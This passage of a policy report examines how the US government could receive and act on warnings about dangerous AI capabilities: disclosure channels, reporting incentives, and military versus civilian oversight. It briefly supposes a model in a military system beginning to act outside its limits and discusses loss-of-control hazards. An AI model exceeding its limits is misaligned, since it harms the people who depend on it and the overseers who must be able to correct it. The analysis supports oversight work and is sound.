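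| Ordinary software flaws | Whoever finds the flaw | The software's maker, sometimes with a coordinator | A short delay before publication | Often long enough for a fix |
| EternalBlue | The NSA, after the theft | Microsoft | The NSA kept the flaw secret | For more than five years, until someone stole the tool |
| H5N1 papers | Government officials who saw the results | The biosecurity advisory board | Advice to omit details | About six months |
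| Gain-of-function research | Scientists and officials, after laboratory accidents | The White House and the health department | Funding pauses and reviews | For federally funded work, but not for private work |

Restrictions lasted longest when few people had the dangerous knowledge or tools. Voluntary review suited a field of a few dozen cryptographers, and the NSA kept EternalBlue to itself for years. But even a sole holder can lose control of a dangerous tool if its security is poor, as the theft of EternalBlue showed.

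A physical or commercial bottleneck can let officials control a capability even when more people hold it. Export officials could control encryption while identifiable firms shipped it in finished products, but they lost control when it became a file that anyone could download. Health officials can withhold money from laboratories that need it.

Early warning made the least difference on its own. Hellman asked the NSA for guidance before his conflict with it began, and got none. In the H5N1 case, officials did respond, but the experiments were already over. A warning has to come while there is still something to restrict, and reach someone prepared to answer it.

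Trust affects whether people give warnings at all. Researchers report software flaws partly because they expect to publish later and get the credit, just as physicists kept the original dates on their delayed papers under Gregory Breit's wartime system. The NSA damaged trust in itself by misleading people. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher widely used by banks. Declassified documents later showed that the NSA had pressed IBM, the designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. That made the key 256 times easier to find by trial and error than a 64-bit one.

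Six cases, chosen because they are well known, cannot show how much weight each feature deserves. But they suggest that the company in the opening case starts in a good position. Only it has the model, it found the danger before release, and running the model for many users takes a lot of expensive chips. The company may not be alone for long, as officials found when GPT-5.6 followed Claude Mythos Preview within three months.

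## What would make a reporting channel work?

In 2026 companies took warnings about AI models to the White House, the Treasury, CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre. No single office had the job of collecting these warnings, judging how serious they were and passing them to whoever could act.

The most developed plan for such an office is Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a proposal from June 2024 that draws on interviews with 66 experts. It adapts the practice that researchers use for software flaws. "Dual-use capabilities" here means dangerous capabilities, many of which could also help defenders. The process has five steps:

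1. A "finder" reports the capability. This could be the developer, a hired tester, an independent researcher, a government evaluator or an employee. Ideally the law would require developers to report, while others could volunteer.
2. A single government coordinator receives the report on a standard form. The form covers the tests, their results, the planned safeguards and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing model.
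3. The coordinator's staff sort reports by severity. They would use something like the scale CISA applies to software flaws, which runs from "Track" to "Act".
4. The coordinator sends serious reports to a working group of "defender" agencies for that kind of danger.
5. The defenders check the result and respond, for example by fixing weak systems or asking the developer for tighter security. If hundreds of people could die, they alert the President and the National Security Council.

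The proposal estimates that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. This budget would pay for sorting reports, but the government would need separate money to test models.

CISA would lead on cyberattacks, the health department on biological weapons, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency on nuclear weapons. The coordinator would handle loss of control, because no existing agency clearly covers it. Under the tentative list, Pentagon offices would join some groups but lead none, and the NSA would not be in the cyber group. Executive Order 14409 took nearly the opposite approach by letting the NSA's Director decide which models count as covered.

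### The proposal's own example

The proposal describes an imaginary case much like the opening one. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become far better at attacking critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer strengthens its security and restricts the model's release.

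Federal agencies then work with the developer to use the model itself to find flaws in several sectors, so that the owners can fix them. Policymakers also require developers to guard better against foreign theft. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks American infrastructure, with very little effect.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview resembled the first half of this example, except that CISA at first got only a briefing and could not check the result itself. Defenders also had less than a year, because officials reportedly thought GPT-5.6 had similar abilities within three months. The example depends on owners installing the fixes, which many had not done when WannaCry struck.

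The plan can work only if potential attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. News of Mythos leaked before its launch, so the head start depended on restricting access.

### Which parts exist?

| Part of the proposal | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports | Nothing federal since January 2025 | A duty to report dangerous capabilities |
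| Single coordinator | The Commerce Department's testing centre is industry's main contact, and a Treasury-led clearinghouse handles software flaws | One office that collects warnings about every kind of danger |
| Shared severity scale | Companies' own thresholds and a classified cyber benchmark | A public scale that developers and agencies both use |
| Defender groups | The TRAINS Taskforce gives feedback on tests | A named agency to lead the response to each danger |
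| Government testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More staff, and access that doesn't depend on the developer's consent |
| Using the model for defence | Project Glasswing and up to 30 days of government access | A guarantee that defenders get enough time |

The government has made more progress on testing and defensive use, which give companies something in return for cooperating, than on requiring anyone to report or respond.

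Congress has taken small steps towards a shared vocabulary. One bill would have NIST adapt its National Vulnerability Database, a widely used catalogue of software flaws, to cover AI, according to Rep. Ross's office (2026). In June the House Science Committee passed a similarly named bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (*Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*). Both bills appear to deal with flaws in AI systems, but a model that hacks well when asked may have no flaw to report.

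### The false alarm problem

When dangerous models are rare, even a good test can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose the government tests 40 models in a year, 2 of which are dangerous, and the test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models.

- It flags 90% of the 2 dangerous models, or 1.8 on average.
- It also flags 10% of the 38 safe models, or 3.8.

The test therefore flags about 5.6 models. About two-thirds of those are safe, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1. Most flags would be correct only if the test wrongly flagged fewer than about 4.7% of safe models.

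These numbers are a strong argument against any automatic military response. If the Pentagon had standing orders to disconnect or seize every flagged model, it would act against about two safe models for every dangerous one. Each mistake could cut off hospitals or banks using the same data centre, and developers would have good reason to stop volunteering models for testing. The test would also miss a dangerous model about once every five years.

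Officials could do much better by testing the flagged models again. If the second test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would still flag about 2 models, 1.6 of which would be dangerous. But officials would now miss a dangerous model about once every two and a half years. The improvement would also be smaller if both tests shared a weakness, such as simulated networks with no defenders.

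There is usually time for a second test while the model is still on the developer's servers. The developer can restrict access in the meantime, which is easy to reverse. If the model has already escaped, officials may have to act at once, but they would be responding to an actual event, not just a test score.

The 90% figure also obscures a question of judgement. Nobody disputes whether a model has completed a 32-step attack, so officials are more likely to misjudge whether it could do the same to a well-defended company.

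### Does it pay to report?

A developer may suspect that reporting will cost more than staying quiet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report carries a 10% chance of a government order that costs the company $1 billion. The expected cost of reporting is then $100 million. If the company conceals the finding, it has a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty for concealment must exceed $2 billion for reporting to cost less, because 5% of $2 billion is $100 million.

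State fines are far below that. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Even a company that was certain to be caught would pay less in fines than the expected cost of reporting.

Larger penalties would also be unlikely to reach $2 billion. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow ordinary penalties of up to $2 million a day, so a company would have to break the rules for at least 1,000 days. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover exceeds $2 billion only for companies with annual turnover above about $67 billion.

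Fines are not the only thing Congress could change, however. The penalty needed falls quickly if reporting becomes safer or concealment becomes harder:

| Situation | Chance of an order after a report | Chance of discovery if concealed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 5% | $2 billion |
| Safer reporting | 1% | 5% | $200 million |
| Harder concealment | 10% | 50% | $200 million |
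| Both | 1% | 50% | $20 million |

The calculation leaves out several reasons why a company might report anyway. If officials discovered a concealed danger, they might impose the $1 billion order as well as a fine. If they were certain to do so, a fine of more than $1 billion would be enough. The company could also lose customers and government contracts. If the model later helped someone cause a disaster, victims could sue and use the hidden test result as evidence. But the victims' lawyers might also try to obtain a report the company had sent to the government, so liability does not always encourage reporting.

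The people who make the decision also have consciences. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly called for a "right to warn" about AI risks. Employees also make secrets hard to keep. If 50 people knew about a test result and each had an independent 1% chance of telling someone outside, the chance of discovery would be about 40%, and the penalty needed would be about $250 million.

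Outsiders can also find a danger once a model is released, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A company that kept its model in-house would face less of this scrutiny, so companies are most tempted to hide a danger before release, when a warning is also most useful.

### Making it safer to report

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a report to punish the person or company that made it. The 2024 proposal would model one on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that lawfully share information about cyber threats. Testers may need protection too. For example, someone who prompts a model for nuclear secrets might commit a crime just by receiving the answer.

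The objection to immunity is that a company could report a danger to gain it and then carry on as before. Congress could avoid this by protecting companies from fines for what they disclose, but not from measures to contain the model. That would be sensible, but it would do little to reassure a developer that mainly fears an order like the one Anthropic received. It would probably help more if officials promised to retest the model and hear the company's case before issuing an order, except in an emergency.

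Developers also worry that officials will leak their trade secrets. Leaving technical methods off the form would reduce this risk, and the Freedom of Information Act already lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public. Still, a foreign spy with access to a central collection of warnings would learn which models were most worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service has raised a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, which could concentrate sensitive model details in federal systems. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the government had acted on a warning.

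### Deadlines and evaluators inside companies

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would set a clear deadline. Developers of models designated by the Commerce Department would have seven days from discovery to file a report, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Besides incidents, the bill covers dangerous capabilities, including those that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. It would probably cover the opening case if the department had designated the model.

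A deadline could prevent delays like the four weeks OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it. But it would not make companies look for problems, and a company that tested less would have less to report. A short deadline could also produce hasty reports and more false alarms. Moran's bill partly addresses this by letting companies file an initial report and add details later.

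Evaluators inside the company could make concealment harder because they could see results before managers had decided how to describe them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside companies. They would raise the chance of discovery only if they had the right to contact the government directly, because a confidentiality agreement could otherwise keep them quiet.

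It also matters who pays outside evaluators, since those who depend on a company for future work may hesitate to upset it. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer said outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

### A second recipient outside the Pentagon

If a warning went only to the NSA, no other agency could tell whether the NSA had ignored the danger or kept the model's abilities for its own use. Moran's bill would send reports to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs of the most serious ones. The department could also share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement.

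Having two recipients would make a warning harder to suppress, but more people could leak it. Each recipient might also assume that the other was dealing with the problem, unless the law named one to lead. Choosing the Commerce Department creates another difficulty because it can issue export orders. The 2024 proposal suggested that companies might be more willing to report to the AI testing centre, since NIST is not a regulator, but the centre is also part of the Commerce Department.

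Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA a much stronger role. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Congress could add a civilian recipient to that process while keeping the NSA's expertise.

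### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the classified benchmark and makes the final decision on which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These non-profit centres already do classified work and do not rely on AI developers for money.

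A centre would test the model in an isolated environment and report that it exceeded the threshold, did not exceed it, or was "undetermined". The NSA's Director would still make the final decision. Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. That would be enough evaluations to retest every flagged model in the false alarm example, but not to test all 40 models.

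The extra step would take up part of a review period of at most 30 days. The proposed centres also depend on the Pentagon for work, so they might hesitate to contradict the NSA. Liu concedes that they are not perfectly insulated but considers them a significant improvement. Even a fully independent centre could catch only measurement errors, because it would still have to use the government's threshold. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a similar centre for the Commerce Department, giving the government testing capacity outside the Pentagon.

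Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review, while keeping the detailed tests classified. This would resemble the public limits in export rules. A developer might aim just below the published threshold, so officials would need to update it often.

Liu's other proposal is for NIST to consult the public and then publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive a covered model early. These might include a clear role in protecting critical infrastructure, good security and a willingness to log how they use the model. Without such criteria, access could go to the companies with the best connections. However, a small water company might need the model because its security is poor, which would also disqualify it. The criteria would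 need to let such a company benefit indirectly, perhaps by having a qualified partner use the model to search its systems for flaws.

### An investigations board

On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The board would need a majority vote to open a case and could not regulate anyone. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov.

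That protection could encourage engineers to speak honestly about what went wrong, but it could also frustrate victims who wanted the board to hold a company responsible. The board's place inside CISA is awkward because the board might need to examine CISA's own slow response. This could have happened if attackers had used a Mythos-like model while the agency was still waiting for access.

Democratic Senator Ed Markey proposed a more independent board in September. Its five members would need Senate confirmation, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, which also notes criticism that AI companies have too much control over investigations of their own models. The board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary system for anonymous reports of near-misses, as ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity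 Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* explains. Anonymity might offer little protection in a field with so few leading developers, since the details of a near-miss could reveal whose model was involved.

Both boards would mostly examine events that had already happened, so they would have little to do in the opening case. Their findings could still improve the channel by showing which warnings officials had received before an attack and why they had not acted. Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January. But House Democrats will then be in the majority, and they plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). A similar board could therefore be back on the agenda in 2027.

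## Should the military be in charge?

The Pentagon already plays a large role in judging dangerous AI models, because the Director of the NSA decides which ones count as covered frontier models. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would expand that role by generally requiring developers to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The main alternative is for the NSA to advise a civilian body that makes the decision.

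### The case for military leadership

The best argument for putting the military in charge is its skill. People at the NSA and Cyber Command break into defended foreign networks as part of their job, so they are well placed to judge whether a model that took over a simulated network could do the same to a real company's network. The UK's AI Security Institute could not determine this for Claude Mythos Preview.

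The armed forces also have guarded buildings and staff with clearances, which matter if foreign spies are after the model. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, thinks it entirely possible that China can already steal model weights from American developers. He argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that, if so, China would have fuller access to the best models than the US government has.

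In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, wants the national security agencies to build their own means of checking whether models can be trusted, including a test range and independent evaluation. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, favours a chain of command in which named people are responsible for how AI is used. Both were writing about AI that the government itself uses, so their arguments only partly support military authority over a private company's model.

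Supporters can also point to the military's round-the-clock command centres and its long experience with dangerous materials. A staffed command centre would not have left OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach unread for almost 36 hours. But the FBI runs a centre like this too, and the Army's record with anthrax is mixed.

Most of these strengths help with testing a model, guarding it or responding to an attack. They don't make a general better than a civilian at deciding whether hospitals and banks should get access to a model that might also help criminals.

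### Does the Pentagon have a conflict of interest?

An agency that wants to use a dangerous capability may be a poor judge of whether anyone should have it. President Trump's instructions to the national security agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) are useful evidence here. He signed the memorandum on 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409.

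Much of NSPM-11 is about speed, and it requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies must also use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memo's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows.

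But NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Agencies must test the systems they adopt, and commanders remain responsible for lawful use. The memo also offers willing developers help with security, such as threat intelligence, joint practice attacks and staff vetting.

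Readers disagree about which side matters more. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting caution first to putting speed first, while Horowitz sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than change. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the promises about civil liberties as lip service.

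The memo does give the Defense Secretary and the NSA's Director a conflict of interest, because they have to speed up the use of advanced models and also write the tests for them. Its requirements for caution apply to systems the government adopts, and it has no rule for when the NSA should restrict a private model. Even its definition of "AI incident response" covers systems that perform badly or lose data, but not a model that is dangerous because it hacks extremely well.

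The NSA could still be careful about public release despite this conflict. In the opening case, the agency might want to use the company's model against foreign networks, and it would gain an advantage if nobody else had one. It could be strict about releasing the model but lenient about its own use, much as it kept EternalBlue secret while using it for years. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would be little help because it deals with individual software flaws.

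The rule against disabling systems could also hinder containment. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that a model inside a military system had begun to act outside its limits. The developer would probably understand the fault best, but it would have to persuade officials to switch the model off. The rule has a sensible purpose, since soldiers could die if a supplier cut off a system during a mission, but it works only if the military can recognise the fault and respond quickly. Congress would also have to reconcile the rule with the shutdown duties in the AI Kill Switch Act.

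### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Critics of putting the military in charge also fear that developers will stop reporting to a department that may punish them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the main evidence for this.

Anthropic was one of four American companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In later negotiations, it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It said today's models were too unreliable to control such weapons, and it considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

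On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy could use to sabotage or spy on military systems. He also said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The department made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the use of both in court on 9 March.

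Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe the divided results:

| Government action | What it did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive | Told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | A federal judge in California blocked it temporarily on 26 March |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Threatened Anthropic's business with companies that also worked for the military | The same judge blocked the designation temporarily on 26 March, and permanently blocked both on 27 August for violating the Constitution and administrative law |
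| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Supported an order to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September |

The Pentagon can therefore refuse to use Anthropic's products, but it can't enforce Hegseth's order that its contractors avoid the company altogether. That doesn't settle who should set limits on military AI. The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. But the government's own lawyers may decide what counts as lawful, at least until a court disagrees. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits.

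The dispute gives companies less reason to avoid reporting dangerous capabilities than it first appears, because the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting how it could use the models, not for warning about them. The dispute did not stop Anthropic from privately warning officials about Mythos roughly a month after the designations. The Pentagon contract was also small for Anthropic, whose sales in May were running at more than $47 billion a year.

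A smaller developer might be more frightened. Some defence contractors reportedly stopped using Claude soon after Hegseth's announcement, and the first court order came four weeks later. A company that sold mainly to such contractors could lose much of its income in that time, even if it eventually won in court.

A company that warns the Pentagon about a dangerous capability also reveals that it has something the military may want. If the company expects the Pentagon to then demand unrestricted use, it has a reason to warn a civilian agency instead, or to say nothing. It would still risk punishment if it went to a civilian agency, as the June export order showed.

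The appeals court's ruling also creates a practical problem, because the removal order could cut off the NSA's specialists from some of the most capable models. There is one way around this in NSPM-11, which lets agencies make exceptions of up to a year for testing or sharing threat intelligence when they would otherwise have to end a contract. A similar exception for every developer, whatever its disputes with the department, would help keep warnings coming.

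### How carefully does the Pentagon manage its own AI?

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026. The projects included tools that pick out targets, process surveillance and help commanders make decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* summarises what one official from each project told the investigators:

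- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, although the principles encourage this.

Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which are non-binding guidance. Some projects were also at an early stage. A careful team should find some risks, so finding them is not a bad sign in itself. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because someone has to notice that a system is misbehaving before anyone can correct it, as NSPM-11 requires.

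The office that promotes the principles is also understaffed. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for it in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The department accepted a recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October. In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

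Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how the Pentagon usually behaves, and none of them involved containing a commercial model. The NSA's specialists might do much better at containing one. But the Pentagon has so few people checking its own AI that it would need many more to oversee other organizations' AI.

### Secrecy, concentrated power and rival states

Military leadership would probably mean more secrecy, which could hide mistakes. Under the unpublished August framework, neither the government nor the companies have to disclose a review's results or even that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra only because Sam Altman said so in September. He called the process "productive", but outsiders can't check that.

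Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes the opposite view, arguing that the government has little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It argues that officials mainly want a head start on new cyber capabilities, and that this is worth keeping private. But if the head start includes offensive hacking, outsiders have even more reason to ask who oversees the agency that benefits.

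Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects to how much discretion is involved. He argues that treating AI safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such important decisions in public. Horowitz supports military accountability in principle, but warns that it works only if the people in charge respect checks and balances. He doubts people trust the current White House to do so.

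Putting a civilian agency in charge would not automatically solve this problem, because the Commerce Secretary answers to the same President as the Defense Secretary. Inspectors general, courts and congressional committees can all check the military. It matters more whether these bodies are allowed to see the evidence and whether someone outside the agency can overrule it.

Other countries would also notice who was in charge. If the Pentagon had custody of a model, China might suspect that it meant to use it. NSPM-11 would encourage that suspicion, since the memo's stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Putting a civilian agency in charge might not reassure Beijing much, particularly if it were the Energy Department, which builds nuclear weapons. Telling China what the model can do and who may use it would probably help more, though it could also show that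 the model was worth stealing.

### What are the civilian alternatives?

CAISSI is the obvious civilian candidate because it already has testing agreements with the leading developers, but it is weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April it hired a director who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

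CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. A civilian tester in this position couldn't easily challenge the NSA.

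The Energy Department is stronger technically. It is a civilian department, but its national laboratories have cleared scientists and decades of experience with secret weapons work. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to join an evaluation programme run by the department before deploying them. The laboratories would be particularly good at judging nuclear dangers, but like every other agency, they would have to compete with AI companies for experts on loss of control.

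A different approach is to place government examiners inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short anonymous paper that circulated in November, compares this with the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in its contractors' factories. The examiners would have full access to models and buildings but could look only at national security risks. Companies that supplied AI for high-risk military work and knowingly hid serious dangers could face penalties and lawsuits.

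The examiners would use a public hazard scale covering cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it together within six months. Each level would specify the safeguards a company needed, as biosafety levels do for laboratories. The scale would give developers and agencies the shared vocabulary they lack. Its ratings would be less certain than those of nuclear sites, which officials can rate largely by how much radioactive material they hold. A model's rating would depend on what testers managed to get it to do, so it might change after a better test.

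Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a similar plan in August, with binding federal standards and government examiners. It then wrote a fictional account of a company living under the plan, which comes close to the opening case. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners works inside the company, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. The rest happens in stages:

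1. The company gives 45 days' notice before its own staff start using a new model.
2. Specialists from a national laboratory spend up to 30 days testing a version without safeguards.
3. They find that the model is better at hacking than the company's tests had suggested, and that it crosses a danger threshold.
4. The lead examiner sends the company a formal letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan.
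5. Internal use stops until the company has added safeguards, because the company's own published rules require this.

Having separate teams is a good idea, since examiners who spend years at one company may grow too friendly with it. But in the story, the company disagrees with the testers and then does what they want, while a real company might sue or argue for months about whether the testers were right. The plan includes an emergency power to deal with severe dangers, but no one in the story has to use it.

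Another possibility is civilian command with military support. In the opening case, a civilian official would receive the company's warning, NSA specialists would test the model and help protect its weights, and the official would decide on any restrictions. If the Defense Secretary strongly disagreed, he could appeal to the President, much as the military could under the 1946 settlement on atomic energy. This would also fit existing law, because the armed forces generally can't enforce orders against American companies.

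The weakness of this arrangement is that the civilian official might accept whatever the NSA said. To question a classified test result, the official would need experts with security clearances who don't work for the Pentagon. The national laboratories could provide some of them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA leadership | The NSA's Director | Skill in cyber operations | The agency also wants to use the models |
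| CAISSI | The Commerce Department | Existing agreements with developers | Little money and no permanent leader |
| Energy Department | The Energy Secretary | Secure laboratories and weapons expertise | Less experience with AI companies |
| Resident examiners | A federal regulator | They can see problems early | They need a new law and many skilled staff |
| Civilian command with military support | A civilian official, with an appeal to the President | The agency that uses the model doesn't have the final say | The official may be unable to challenge the NSA |

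### What has the new Congress said it will do?

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They have promised to investigate AI companies and plan to ask how the companies disclose safety incidents. They have not agreed on who should oversee dangerous models. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers are also undecided about whether federal rules should override state laws and whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI.

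In the House, the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special AI panel as of October. Some future committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to find out what happened through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, and then inform Congress. The caucus could help a warning reach lawmakers, but it has no power to give orders.

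The leading bills would rely on a civilian regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both use independent organisations for the testing.

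Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Most other measures would take 18 months to start, but a rival can match a dangerous model within months.

None of the three is likely to become law easily. A bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, overriding President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks some narrower measures might attract that much support, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches.

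He also suggests adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass, and the annual defence bill is an obvious choice. The armed services committees, which mainly oversee the Pentagon, write that bill. Senate bill S. 5601, for example, would send contractors' reports to the Defense Secretary. The quickest way to pass a reporting law could therefore give the military a larger role, even though the three bills above would put the Commerce Department in charge.
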